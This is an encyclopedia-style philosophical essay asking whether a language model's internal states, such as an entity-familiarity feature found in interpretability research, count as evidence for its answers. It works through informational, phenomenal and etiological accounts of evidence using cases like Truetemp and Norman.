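# Whether internal states of trained AI models can count as evidence

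## What the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that continue text. As a model turns input into output, it passes through a series of internal states, which are patterns of activity that researchers can record, partly interpret and alter. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked what makes one thing evidence for another, and how a belief that rests on evidence differs from one that something merely caused. The question here is whether an internal state that leads to a model's output is evidence for that output or only its cause.

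### One model in three versions

Suppose that a language model has an internal state that occurs when the name in a question is familiar, meaning roughly that the name appeared often in the model's training text. The model answers the question if the state occurs and otherwise outputs that it does not know. Researchers ask the model 1,000 questions about the birthplaces of writers. The state occurs for 500 of the names, and 450 of the model's 500 answers are correct. The researchers then force the model to answer the remaining 500 questions, and only 50 of those answers are correct. On this test, at least, the state is correlated with having the right answer, and the strength of the correlation is easy to calculate.

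Now suppose that there are three versions of the model, and that they give the same results on the test, question by question.

In version A, training built the link between the familiarity state and answering. At first, the model answered or declined more or less regardless of the name. The training procedure checked each answer against the facts. Answers the model gave while the state was present were mostly correct, so training strengthened the link.

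In version B, the link came from a disk fault, not from training. The model declined every question until the fault changed some of its numbers at random and happened to connect the familiarity state to answering. The fault could just as easily have connected answering to a state that occurs when the question contains a comma.

In version C, training did strengthen the link, but it rewarded confidence rather than correctness. Human raters who could not check the answers gave high marks to those that sounded sure, and the model's answers sound sure when a name is familiar. This does no harm for writers' birthplaces, because people who write about them confidently are generally right. But people also confidently repeat false stories about politicians, whose names are just as familiar, and the test included no politicians.

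In which of these versions is the state evidence for the answer?

Anyone who judges by the test results alone has to treat the three versions alike. In version B, only the origin of the link is accidental, though many people will still want to set that version apart because of it. Once the link exists, the answers come out right because familiar names are the ones the model has stored facts about. Similarly, someone who finds a good watch in the street is lucky to find it, but luck doesn't explain why it keeps showing the right time. Any problem with version C is different, since its link arose in a regular way but its success depends on which questions the researchers chose.

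Versions A and B could also contain exactly the same numbers. If the state is evidence in A but not in B, then whether something is evidence depends on the past, and no inspection of the present model could settle it. The example leaves open how A and B would do with politicians, though training like A's would have tended to weaken the link wherever familiar names went with wrong answers.

The familiarity state has real counterparts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found internal patterns that promote an "I can't answer" response and are active by default when a user asks a question. Other patterns, which respond to known names and known answers, suppress them. So the model replies "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but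 apologises when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it has no information about. The mechanism can fail. When asked for the title of a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-name patterns were weakly active at the time, and the researchers suggest that the model recognised the name without having the answer.

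Ferrando and colleagues had already reported a similar result in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). When they strengthened an "unknown entity" pattern in the small model Gemma 2 2B, it declined almost every question. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extends this research to Polish. Lindsey and colleagues connect the default refusal with a late stage of training that discourages made-up answers, which would place Claude 3.5 Haiku nearest to version A. That is only a guess, because training meant to discourage invention may in practice reward answers that look candid to the people rating them.

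### Weights, activations and training steps

The versions differ in what set the strength of a link between internal states. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple units, or "neurons", in which each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies each input by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed while the model answers a question, but activations change with every input. An internal state is therefore a pattern of activations, and a link between one state and another depends on the weights.

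A toy version of the example makes this concrete. Let there be one unit whose activity leads to "I don't know", and let it receive a constant push of 2 whenever someone asks a question. The familiarity state has an activation of 3 for a familiar name and 0 for an unfamiliar one, and the weight between it and the "I don't know" unit is −1. With an unfamiliar name the sum is 2 + (0 × −1) = 2, so the unit is active and the model declines. With a familiar name the sum is 2 + (3 × −1) = −1. The unit stays silent and the model answers. The whole dispute about versions A, B and C concerns where that −1 came from. (In real models a link of this kind runs through a great many weights.)

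Training sets the weights in small steps. At each step the model processes some examples, a formula called the loss function scores how far its output falls short of the goal, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. One step might move the weight in the toy example from −0.50 to −0.51. Training repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining the goal is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. In posttraining developers adapt the model to conversation, first with selected examples of good responses and then with responses that people have ranked. The raters of version C belong to this second stage. Each step depends only on the score, so if sounding sure and being right get the same score on every training example, the steps cannot favour one over the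 other.

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so researchers look for patterns that they can match to something a person would recognise, such as a known name, a US state or a request for a capital city. They call these patterns "features". Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by training a substitute network, with about 30 million features, to imitate parts of the original model, and they concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". A phrase like "the familiarity state" is therefore a researcher's label for a pattern and may describe it poorly.

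### Beliefs, reasons and justification

To believe something is to take it to be true, and some beliefs are better justified than others. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) counts perceptual beliefs about nearby objects in good light as justified, and beliefs that come from wishful thinking or shoddy guesswork as unjustified. A true belief can still be unjustified, as when someone believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even and happens to be right. Most philosophers also allow that a justified belief can be false.

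A reason to believe something is a consideration that counts in favour of its truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidence* (2006), it is natural to treat "reason to believe" and "evidence" as near synonyms. Philosophers call information that cancels a reason's support a defeater. If a man tells you his name is Fritz, you have reason to believe it until you learn that he is a pathological liar. For the familiarity state, a defeater might be the discovery that an obscure novelist shares his name with a famous footballer.

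A person can also have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things from which a third follows. He believes the third only because he wishes it were true, so that belief is unjustified even though he has good reasons for it. The missing relation is basing, which holds between a belief and the grounds on which the person actually holds it. A model could be in the same position if it had a state that favours an answer but the answer came entirely from something else.

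Lyons (2022), in *Cognitive diversity and the contingency of evidence*, describes two people who watch litmus paper turn blue and conclude that the solution is alkaline. One of them knows that blue litmus indicates alkalinity and the other is guessing. The first is better justified, and the natural explanation is that she has more evidence, namely the blue paper plus her knowledge of what blue means. Lyons limits evidence to what someone does or could base a belief on, and points out that ordinary people do not base their beliefs on laws of nature they have never heard of. This restriction also rules out counting version A's history of checked answers as extra evidence that version B lacks, because the model has no access to its training history when it answers a question about a novelist. It has the familiarity state and the weights. So if A and B differ, the history would have to matter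 by making the familiarity state count as evidence in A, rather than by giving the model more to base its answer on.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Much of the question still applies if they do not, because an output, like a belief, can be true or false, can depend on one internal state and not on another, and can come from a process that usually gives true results or from one that does not.

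### Information, support and an observer's judgement

The philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Beddor repeats Richard Feldman's remark that we might even be willing to say such a thermometer "knows" how warm it is. The comparison is also useful here because we can ask three questions about a thermometer that are easily confused but can have different answers.

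One question is whether the height of a thermometer's column carries information about the temperature. It does if the height varies with the temperature, whether or not anyone looks at it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that is always at 20 degrees is always right but carries no information about the temperature. The philosopher Peter Achinstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, makes the same point with the example of a rash, which may be a sign of a disease even if no medical expert is aware of the connection.

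Whether an observer can judge the temperature from the column is a separate question, because it depends on what the observer knows. A thermometer without markings carries as much information as any other, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know which heights correspond to which temperatures. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high works well for someone who knows about the error.

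Another question is whether the reading supports anything for the device itself. This question hardly arises for a wall thermometer, because nothing in the device depends on the reading. If the thermometer is wired to a heater, however, the reading controls an output. When the reading is three degrees too high and the dial is set to 20, the heater switches off at 17. An owner who knows about the error can still work out the exact temperature, but the device leaves the room cold. Even if the thermometer is accurate, most people would probably say that the cold simply switched the heater on, not that the thermostat had evidence that the room was cold. A state can reliably cause appropriate outputs without obviously being a reason for them.

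Neuroscience has a version of the same confusion. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) complain that neuroscientists tend to ask what an experimenter can read off a recording, when they should ask what the rest of the brain can do with the signal. If a neuron fires every time an animal sees a certain object, but its firing rate never influences anything else in the brain, then the rate is not part of how the brain represents that object. They refuse to call a signal "information" if no receiver uses it, whereas Achinstein would still call it a sign. This disagreement is largely about a word, and Millière and Buckner avoid it by separating two conditions. A state must carry information about some feature of the world, and the system must use that information in producing its behaviour. Researchers can check the first condition with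 a probe, a small classifier trained to read the feature off the model's activations. A successful probe does not show that the second condition is met, because a model may contain information that plays no part in its output.

A model can also use a state without that state supporting its answer. In all three versions of the example, the model uses the state, and the state carries information about whether the answer will be correct, at least for answers about writers. An observer who has seen the test results can therefore rely on the state too, much as someone who cannot read weather charts can rely on a competent meteorologist's forecast. Knowing how the model was trained helps the observer further, since someone who knows how version C came about will trust its answers about politicians less. None of this settles whether the state supports the answer for the model itself, which is where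 the three versions seem to differ.

Theories of representation give one reason to think that they do. Millière and Buckner note that a state which carries information and has effects may still be a mere link in a causal chain, with nothing to make it correct or mistaken. It can be wrong only if there is something it is supposed to track, and many philosophers look for this in a history of selection, which for a model means training. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related argument about belief. It matters, on this argument, whether developers chose the training text because it was true or the text merely happened to be true, since arguably only in the first case is being truthful part of the states' purpose. Applied to the example, this would favour version A. The link in version B would have no function, however well it works. The link in version C would have the function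 of producing answers that sound sure, which it performs just as well when the answers are false.

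## Conceptual analysis: three accounts of what makes a state evidence

Whether the familiarity state is evidence involves two questions that Lyons separates in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*. The first is what kind of thing can serve as evidence at all. Lyons's restriction of evidence to what someone does or could base a belief on addresses this question, and a state can meet it without being good evidence. Someone who expects a promotion because she believes that Jupiter is in her sign has evidence in this thin sense, since she bases her expectation on that belief. The second question is what makes evidence good, so that a belief based on it is justified. Her belief about Jupiter is not good evidence, so it doesn't justify her expectation.

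If outputs can stand in for beliefs, the familiarity state seems to pass the easier test in all three versions of the model, because each version bases its answer on the state. The remaining dispute is about what makes evidence good. Lyons (2022) sorts philosophers' answers into three groups. On an informational account, the quality of evidence depends on its logical or probabilistic relation to the conclusion. On a phenomenal account, it depends on how things consciously seem to the thinker. On an etiological account, it depends on the kind of causal path that leads from the evidence to the belief. Lyons argues for the etiological account, so his objections to its rivals need checking.

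### Evidence as a matter of probability

Let Pr(p) be the probability of a proposition p, and Pr(p | e) its probability given some evidence e. Beddor sets out two common formulas for evidential support. One requires only that the evidence make p more probable than it was:

e supports p if and only if Pr(p | e) > Pr(p)

The other concerns whether to believe p outright, and sets a threshold t:

e supports believing p if and only if Pr(p | e) > t

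The two formulas can give different results. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, whether or not they contain a comma. If t is 0.9, a comma in a question would support believing the model's answer, even though it doesn't make that answer any more likely to be correct. Anyone who finds this absurd will want good evidence to satisfy both formulas.

Suppose the researchers from the earlier example set a new test of 1,000 questions about writers' nationalities, which are easier to guess from a name than birthplaces are. They again make the model answer every question, and they count the results.

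| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State present | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| State absent | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| All questions | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Before anyone checks for the state, the chance that a given answer is right is 540/1,000, or 0.54. The chance is 360/400, or 0.90, when the state is present and 180/600, or 0.30, when it is absent. So the state's presence raises the probability of a right answer. It also supports believing the answer if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.95.

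Statisticians also use the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the state accompanies right answers with how often it accompanies wrong ones. The state is present for 360 of the 540 right answers (0.667) and 40 of the 460 wrong ones (0.087), a ratio of about 7.7. The odds of a right answer start at 540 to 460, or about 1.17. Multiplying them by the ratio gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. If the ratio stays the same on a harder test where only 20% of answers are right, the odds start at 0.25 and the state raises the probability from 0.20 to about 0.66, which may still be too low to justify answering.

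These figures concern whether the model's answer is right. The state is the same for a Norwegian novelist as for a Japanese one, so on its own it does not favour "Norwegian" over "Japanese". Its occurrence supports the proposition that the model's answer, whatever it is, will be correct. Lyons calls this kind of support state indication and distinguishes it from content indication, where the truth of what someone believes makes a further proposition probable.

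The three versions give the same result on every question, so all of these figures are the same for each version, and an account based only on the figures cannot distinguish them. Adding politicians to the test would lower version C's figures, but versions A and B would still match each other if they contain the same numbers.

This result relies on reading the probabilities as observed frequencies. The informational account that Lyons describes is stricter, because it takes the probabilities to be fixed in advance of experience and the same in every possible world and for every thinker. The figure of 0.90 is a fact about one model and could have been different. A strict informationalist would therefore have to treat the test results as further evidence, and hold that the state and the results together make a right answer probable. The researchers have those results, but the model doesn't.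 Taken alone, a pattern of activations presumably has no bearing, in advance of experience, on whether an answer about a novelist is right. So on the strict reading, the state is part of good evidence for the researchers, but it is not good evidence for any of the three versions.

If the probabilities are instead a thinker's actual degrees of confidence, almost anything can support anything. Beddor borrows the example of a man who starts out certain that space invaders are about and that tin hats protect us from them. His confidence stays at 1 whatever he learns, as long as it is consistent with these beliefs. If the probabilities are the degrees of confidence a reasonable thinker would have, we still need to explain what makes confidence reasonable, which was more or less the original question.

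If they are instead objective probabilities, a different kind of case is a problem for the account. A trainee doctor examines a patient whose symptoms only one disease can cause, but he hasn't learned of the connection. The objective probability of the disease given the symptoms is very high, but the symptoms don't seem to support his believing that the patient has it. The familiarity state could likewise be strongly connected to right answers without the model representing that connection. However, the model has a settled way of getting from the state to an answer, while the trainee has none for getting from symptoms to diseases.

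### Necessary truths and calendar savants

Lyons has two further objections to informational accounts, both about necessary truths. These are truths that could not have been false, such as those of arithmetic, and their probability is 1 whatever the evidence. Lyons imagines correctly guessing the 234th decimal digit of pi and basing the belief on the fact that cats have fur. On the threshold formula, this belief has perfect support. On the other formula, not even a proof would support a theorem, because nothing can raise a probability that is already 1. If a language model adds two numbers correctly, then either any internal state would support the sum perfectly or none would support it at all, depending on the formula.

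A common reply is that the account describes ideal reasoners, who know every logical truth. Lyons answers that idealisation helps in science only when we know what the ideal leaves out. Physicists can treat gas particles as perfectly elastic spheres because real particles behave much the same way, but treating cows as spheres would not help anyone study milk production. He thinks the ideal reasoner is more like the spherical cow, because people form beliefs about logic and mathematics in ways that have little in common with perfect deduction.

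The other objection concerns calendar savants, who can name the weekday of a date decades away, sometimes in less than a second. Lyons's example is 27 January 1927, which was a Thursday. An ordinary person who knows today's date and the rules for leap years has premises that entail this. If he guesses "Thursday", then on an informational account his belief and the savant's both have the best support there could be. That is right for the savant but wrong for the ordinary person, who is only guessing. Lyons makes the same point with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who seems to have intuited truths that other mathematicians could reach only by long proofs or by luck.

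An informationalist can reply that the justified person has additional evidence. This worked for the two people with the litmus paper, one of whom knew more about what blue means, and Lyons accepts that it is often a reasonable move. The savant's additional evidence might be his belief that he is usually right about dates. But if the premises already entail the answer, his track record adds no support, and it would be odd for his justification to rest mainly on it anyway. More importantly, the reply doesn't explain why the ordinary person, who also has premises that entail the answer, is not justified. The corresponding reply for the model is that version A has a second internal state, which registers that familiar names tend to go with right answers. The example doesn't give version A such a state, and if it did, version B would have it too, since its numbers are the same.

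Another reply relies on the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification. In *The Epistemology of Perception*, Siegel and Silins (2011) describe someone who opens a fridge and sees a jar of mustard. Her experience gives her propositional justification, which means it makes it rational for her to believe that there is mustard in the fridge, whether or not she forms the belief. A belief has doxastic justification only if the person forms or keeps it in a rational way. Arthur, who had good reasons for a belief but held it only because he wished it were true, had propositional justification without doxastic justification.

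The philosopher Declan Smithies uses this distinction to keep the informational account for propositional justification. On his view, everyone has propositional justification for every necessary truth, but an actual belief in one is fully justified only if it comes from a reliable process. Lyons agrees about actual beliefs, but objects that the propositionally justified claims of mathematics are then simply the true ones, and asks what justifies them apart from their truth. He adds that a savant seems to have justification that other people lack for claims about dates he has not yet thought about. An informationalist could answer that this difference concerns what the savant can work out, not what the premises support. That answer is coherent, but the informational account then has little bearing on whether anyone's actual belief, or any model's actual output, is justified.

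Neither objection applies directly to the familiarity state, because a writer's nationality is not a necessary truth, and neither is the correctness of a model's answer about it. The trainee doctor example is more relevant. All of these examples suggest that support depends partly on what the thinker can do with the evidence. The test figures already reflect this, since they measure how well one model does when the state is present.

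### Evidence as how things seem

We naturally say that the savant "sees" that the date is a Thursday. Phenomenal accounts treat this seeing as a conscious state, called a seeming, in which a proposition strikes the thinker as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) distinguishes seemings from beliefs using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. Seemings can also concern abstract matters. George Bealer's example is a law of logic that at first seems neither true nor false and then, after a moment's reflection, just seems true.

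In *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, Huemer (2007) defends the principle that appearances of all kinds give at least some justification for belief. The justification disappears if the thinker has a defeater, such as the measurement of the two lines. Huemer sees no reason to trust introspection or intuition more than perception. He also argues that rejecting the principle is self-defeating, roughly because people reject it on the basis of what seems true to them, so if they were right, their rejection would be unjustified. Advocates have since extended the account to reasoning. In *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness*, Moretti (2017) treats Huemer's 2016 theory as the most developed version. On that theory, a special type of seeming helps to justify inferences.

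Elijah Chudnoff holds that an experience justifies a belief when it both represents something as true and makes the thinker seem to be aware of what makes it true, so a bare seeming is not enough. Looking at a diagram and seeing why a circle has the same width in every direction might meet this condition, but a hunch about a horse race would not.

On a phenomenal account, the seeming is the evidence. This handles the savant case well, since he has a seeming that the guesser lacks and therefore has different evidence. But it makes the question about the familiarity state depend on whether a language model has conscious experiences. If the model has none, it has no seemings, and the state gives it no evidence in any of the versions, however accurate its answers are. If it does have experiences, the evidence would be an experience in which the answer seemed correct, and the activation pattern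 might be only one cause of that experience, as activity in the optic nerve is a cause of seeing a tree. Versions A and B would presumably have the same experiences, since they contain the same numbers, and version C could have an equally vivid experience about a false story.

We can avoid the question of consciousness by treating a seeming as a disposition to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses views of this kind about intuitions, and quotes Timothy Williamson, who finds in himself a conscious inclination to believe but no further seeming. A model might well have dispositions to give one answer rather than another. But every answer a model gives comes from some disposition to give it. If that disposition were evidence, a model would have evidence for every answer it gave, including false ones such as the title of a paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write.

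Lyons similarly complains that bad reasoning often seems good to people. Someone who affirms the consequent reasons from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained", even though a street cleaner or a burst pipe could have wet the street. Hasty generalisation can be just as convincing. In another example, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer. For the price of the ball, 10 cents feels like the obvious answer, but the right answer is 5 cents. If feeling obvious were enough to justify a belief, people would be justified in making all of these mistakes, at least until someone corrected them.

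A defender of seemings can accept that conclusion and say that a person who has no hint of the mistake is being reasonable. This is not a silly position, but Lyons points out that it makes the validity of good reasoning irrelevant except as something that may cause a seeming. Chudnoff's stricter condition would exclude many of the bad cases, but Lyons doubts that even ordinary sound reasoning usually comes with so rich an experience. He also notes that the stories about Ramanujan and the savants describe people who keep getting the right answers, with no mention of special experiences.

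### Evidence as the right kind of cause

Etiological accounts start from that last fact. In the version Lyons uses as his main illustration, a piece of evidence is good when a reliable type of process leads from it to the belief. Other versions require the process to express an intellectual virtue, such as care or skill. For Lyons, what is obvious to a savant is what he can easily and reliably get right, so a date can be obvious to him but not to someone who would have to guess it.

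Lyons illustrates this with a simple picture of how people might solve logic problems quickly. They imagine that the premises are true and look for a situation in which the conclusion is false. If they don't find one within a fraction of a second, they judge the argument valid. People using this process accept most valid arguments and sometimes an invalid one. Lyons holds that if the process is reliable overall, all of its results are justified, including the occasional case of affirming the consequent. If it is unreliable, even the results that follow validly are unjustified. Validity still matters, because a process that leads people to accept mostly valid arguments will be more reliable, but a single valid step doesn't justify anything by itself.

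Alvin Goldman, the main developer of reliabilism, has proposed keeping probability as a second requirement. In an example Lyons adapts from him, Shirley and Madeleine hold a belief on the same evidence, which makes the belief probable. Madeleine is practised at judging how strongly evidence supports a claim, while Shirley is guessing. Goldman thinks both have something right, since their beliefs fit the evidence, but only Madeleine is justified. Lyons thinks Shirley has nothing right, and would drop the requirement that a belief fit the evidence. He gives the example of Chad, who sees "p or q" and "not q" and concludes that p. That inference is valid, but Chad would conclude that p from anything of the form "p, some connecting word, q".

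Lyons also argues that a belief can be justified even when its particular evidence is a poor guide. In one thought experiment, Henry drives through a district full of fake barns and looks at the one real barn. His visual experience is a poor indicator of barns there, because most things that look like barns are façades. But Lyons thinks Henry's belief that he sees a barn is justified, because he formed it through ordinary vision, which he also uses to recognize chairs, cats and rocks, and which is reliable even in that district.

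The same reasoning makes version C of the model harder to judge. Suppose we describe its process as answering whenever a name is familiar. Of 10,000 such answers, 9,000 are about writers, athletes and scientists, and 90% of these are right. The other 1,000 are about politicians, and 40% are right. The process is right 85% of the time overall, so an answer about a politician comes from a fairly reliable process. If we instead describe the process as answering when a politician's name is familiar, it is right only 40% of the time. Reliabilists disagree about how to decide which description counts, a difficulty they call the generality problem. Beddor reports Lyons's proposal to follow cognitive science and describe a process by the algorithm it uses, together with any factors, such as lighting or attention, that systematically affect how the algorithm runs. For a language model, the right description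 would then depend on whether the model handles politicians' names by the same internal steps as other names.

This etiological account doesn't automatically separate version A from version B, even though their links have very different histories. The causal path Lyons has in mind leads from the evidence to the belief, and in both versions the path from the familiarity state to the answer runs through the same numbers. If reliability is enough, and the test questions are typical, the state is good evidence in both. To exclude version B, the account would need a further requirement about how the path itself came to exist. Some etiological accounts have one, such as those that require the thinker to have learned or evolved the capacity.

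A reliable path may also be insufficient for a reason unrelated to history. People judge depth partly from the slight difference between the images in their two eyes, and locate sounds partly from the tiny delay between their ears. Hardly anyone knows they use these cues. Lyons denies that such cues are part of a person's evidence, though they help make perception reliable. He holds that to have something as evidence, a thinker must at least be able to detect it and appreciate that it bears on the truth of the belief. He also argues that only beliefs can serve as evidence, which would make experiences causes of belief but not reasons for it. Donald Davidson held a similar view. Much of the support for Lyons's restriction comes from stories about people such as Truetemp, who gets accurate beliefs about the temperature from a device that surgeons put in his head without telling him.

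By that standard, the familiarity state seems more like the delay between the ears than a reason. It may help a model to answer reliably, but nothing in the example suggests that the model can appreciate why familiarity matters. Beddor's account does not require such appreciation. He proposes that a thinker has a reason to believe p if the thinker is in a state that is not a belief and has available a reliable process that tends to turn that state into a belief that p. Other reasons may still defeat this one. If we allow answers to stand in for beliefs, the familiarity state would then be a reason in both versions A and B. So two philosophers who both explain evidence by reliable processes can disagree about whether the state is evidence or merely an input, because they disagree about whether a thinker has to appreciate its evidence.

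### Whether support can vary between thinkers

On an etiological account, the same state can be good evidence for one thinker and not for another. A glimpse of a bird may justify an expert in believing that it is a flycatcher, but not a novice who has the same visual experience. A sensation might reliably indicate a certain chemical in one species and occur at random in another. Lyons calls this view evidence contingency. Its opposite, evidence essentialism, is the view that anything that is evidence for a claim for one thinker at one time must be evidence for that claim for every thinker at every time. Informational accounts imply essentialism. Phenomenal accounts can also be essentialist if they count the seeming as part of the evidence, because the expert and the novice then have different evidence.

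Essentialism has much in its favour. Whether premises support a conclusion seems to be a fact about the premises and the conclusion, which people discover rather than create. Much of the theory of scientific confirmation has assumed this, and it fits the way scientists argue. If two scientists disagree about what an experiment shows, they look at the data and the background theory, and neither would accept "it is evidence for me but not for you" as a reply. When support does seem to vary from person to person, as with the litmus paper, the variation often disappears once we list everything each person knows.

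In another case, a deceiving demon gives Renée experiences just like those of an ordinary person. Her perception is almost always wrong, but most people judge that when she seems to see a tree, she is as justified in believing in it as anyone else would be. Beddor treats this as the most famous objection to the idea that justification requires reliability. An essentialist can easily explain this judgment by saying that Renée has the same evidence as the rest of us and that it supports the same beliefs.

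Lyons's argument for contingency avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what the outside world is like. He appeals to memory, intuition and certain kinds of inference, which work as well in a demon's world as in ours. The variation comes from differences in thinkers' abilities. For example, most people find it easier to reason from "if p then q" and "p" to "q" than from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Both patterns are valid, and a mind with different wiring might find the second easier.

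Lyons's best case concerns beliefs that a person ought to give up. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted his Axiom V, a principle that was inconsistent with other things he believed, and he didn't know this until Bertrand Russell wrote to him. If entailment were all that mattered, Frege would have had a conclusive reason to abandon the axiom before the letter arrived. Lyons thinks that Frege had no such defeater then, and that it would have been much worse for him to keep believing the axiom after the letter than before it. More generally, he thinks that a conflict between someone's beliefs does more damage the easier it is for them to notice.

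An essentialist can accept some of this by saying that abilities affect which evidence a thinker has, but not what that evidence supports. If a counterexample is buried deep in someone's memory, she might have it as evidence only to a slight degree. Lyons recommends this reply to his opponents for memory, but he doesn't think it works for inference, because a person doesn't already have the distant consequences of her beliefs stored somewhere as possible evidence. She would have to work them out, and people differ in how well they can do that.

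This kind of contingency would allow the familiarity state to be good evidence for one model but not for another that processes the same pattern differently. But it gives no reason to treat versions A and B differently, because the variation Lyons defends comes from a thinker's present capacities, and two models with the same numbers have the same capacities.

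## Thought experiments: reliable states that seem to justify nothing

On the simplest etiological account, evidence is good whenever a reliable process leads from it to the belief. Since 1980, critics have described imaginary people whose beliefs come from a very reliable source, such as a brain implant, a tone or a stray sensation, and still seem no better than guesses. A state that causes an output without supporting it is an arbitrary trigger, even if the output is true. These thought experiments test whether a reliable state can still be an arbitrary trigger.

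### Goldman's process reliabilism

The critics' main target is the theory that Alvin Goldman published in 1979. Goldman wanted to say what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence" or "reasonable", which need explaining just as much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed himself psychological notions such as belief and perceptual experience, together with truth and causation. He observed that wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. So he proposed that a belief's justification depends on how often the process behind it gives true results. The theory has two main principles:

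- A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs.
- A belief that someone infers from other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are justified and the inference is conditionally reliable, meaning that it tends to give true conclusions when its premises are true.

Adding up a column of figures is conditionally reliable. If someone misreads the figures, the total will be wrong, but the fault isn't in the addition. Goldman didn't say exactly how reliable a process has to be, though well over half of its results must be true. He also treated the justification a reliable process provides as provisional, since a defeater can remove it.

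Goldman's theory is a form of process reliabilism, which ties a belief's justification to how often the thinker gets things right by going from states of that general sort to beliefs of that general sort. The related theory of indicator reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it rests on something that reliably indicates its truth, which depends on how often that particular belief is true when that particular state occurs. A belief can meet one standard and fail the other, as Henry's did among the fake barns, where his vision was reliable but his experience was a poor indicator of barns.

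### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance makes him believe that the president is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, so it is justified on the simple version of Goldman's theory, but BonJour thinks it obviously isn't.

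Beddor sets out BonJour's argument, which considers two possibilities. Norman has no reason to believe that he is clairvoyant, so if he does believe it, the belief is irrational and can't support any others. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to drop his belief about it. A reliabilist can question this second step. A small child can't explain how she knows that her mother is in the room either, and nobody thinks she should stop believing it. BonJour needs to explain why Norman must meet a standard that the child doesn't.

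In Keith Lehrer's 1990 thought experiment, a surgeon operating on a man called Truetemp secretly implants a device in him. It contains an accurate thermometer and a small computer that turns the readings into thoughts. Truetemp later finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. The precision makes his belief seem more suspect, because ordinary people can't tell the temperature to half a degree and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different.

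In both stories the belief appears from nowhere, and Lyons tests whether basing it on an experience would justify it. In his version, the surgeons have arranged for Truetemp to hear an unusual sound whose pitch rises and falls with the temperature, and the sound leads to the belief. Truetemp has no idea that the pitch has anything to do with the weather. His belief now rests on a conscious state that tracks the truth, but to Lyons it seems exactly as unjustified as before. It would become justified if Truetemp had good reason to believe that the pitch varies with the temperature, so Lyons concludes that Truetemp lacked a belief about the tone rather than a sensation.

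The familiarity state is much like the tone. It varies with something relevant, it leads to the output, and nothing in the example suggests that the model represents the connection between them.

### Cases that isolate the trigger

Norman and Truetemp differ from us in several ways at once. Their powers are new or strange, they know nothing about these powers, and they have background information that ought to make them suspicious. Some simpler cases help separate these features.

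Lyons imagines that an arbitrary sensation, such as an itch, makes him believe that Sacagawea was sixteen and pregnant when she joined the Lewis and Clark expedition. Since the belief is true and facts about 1804 don't change, it is true whenever the itch occurs, and the probability of the belief given the itch is 1. On an indicator theory, the itch therefore justifies the belief. Few people would accept that, because a perfect match between one state and one truth is not enough for justification, as with the thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that is always at 20 degrees.

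A process theory avoids this result only if the process is more general than believing this fact on the basis of this itch. In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña recalls his earlier proposal that the relevant process always has the form "believing p on the basis of e". Lyons objects that the reliability of such a process is the probability of p given e, so the process theory turns back into an indicator theory. In his view, a justified inference has to come from a more general competence, because someone who always infers one particular truth from another may be lucky in the same way every time.

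Chad infers p from any formula of the form "p, some connecting word, q", so he sometimes makes a valid inference by a bad method. He would just as readily infer p from "p or q" and "q", which don't guarantee it. The case counts against the idea that a belief gains justification merely because its grounds happen to support it.

In Richard Feldman's example, a novice birdwatcher has the same visual experience as an expert and jumps to the correct conclusion that the bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. Unlike an itch, the experience is a natural basis for the belief, and it indicates the bird equally well for both people. But the novice would probably have misidentified most other birds. If the expert is justified and the novice isn't, the experience alone is not enough to justify the belief.

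None of these three people uses a reliable process, so they pose no problem for Goldman's original theory. Lyons therefore adds Sarah, who does pose one. She believes that Sacagawea joined the expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby in August 1805. Anyone can work out from this that the baby was born in February 1805, and so that Sacagawea was about six months pregnant when she joined. Sarah's brain goes through the same steps, but entirely unconsciously, because a surgeon operated on her last night without her knowledge. She has no beliefs about when the baby was born, how long pregnancy lasts or even how many months there are in a year, and the conclusion just comes to her. Her process is as reliable and as general as ours, yet Lyons judges that she isn't justified.

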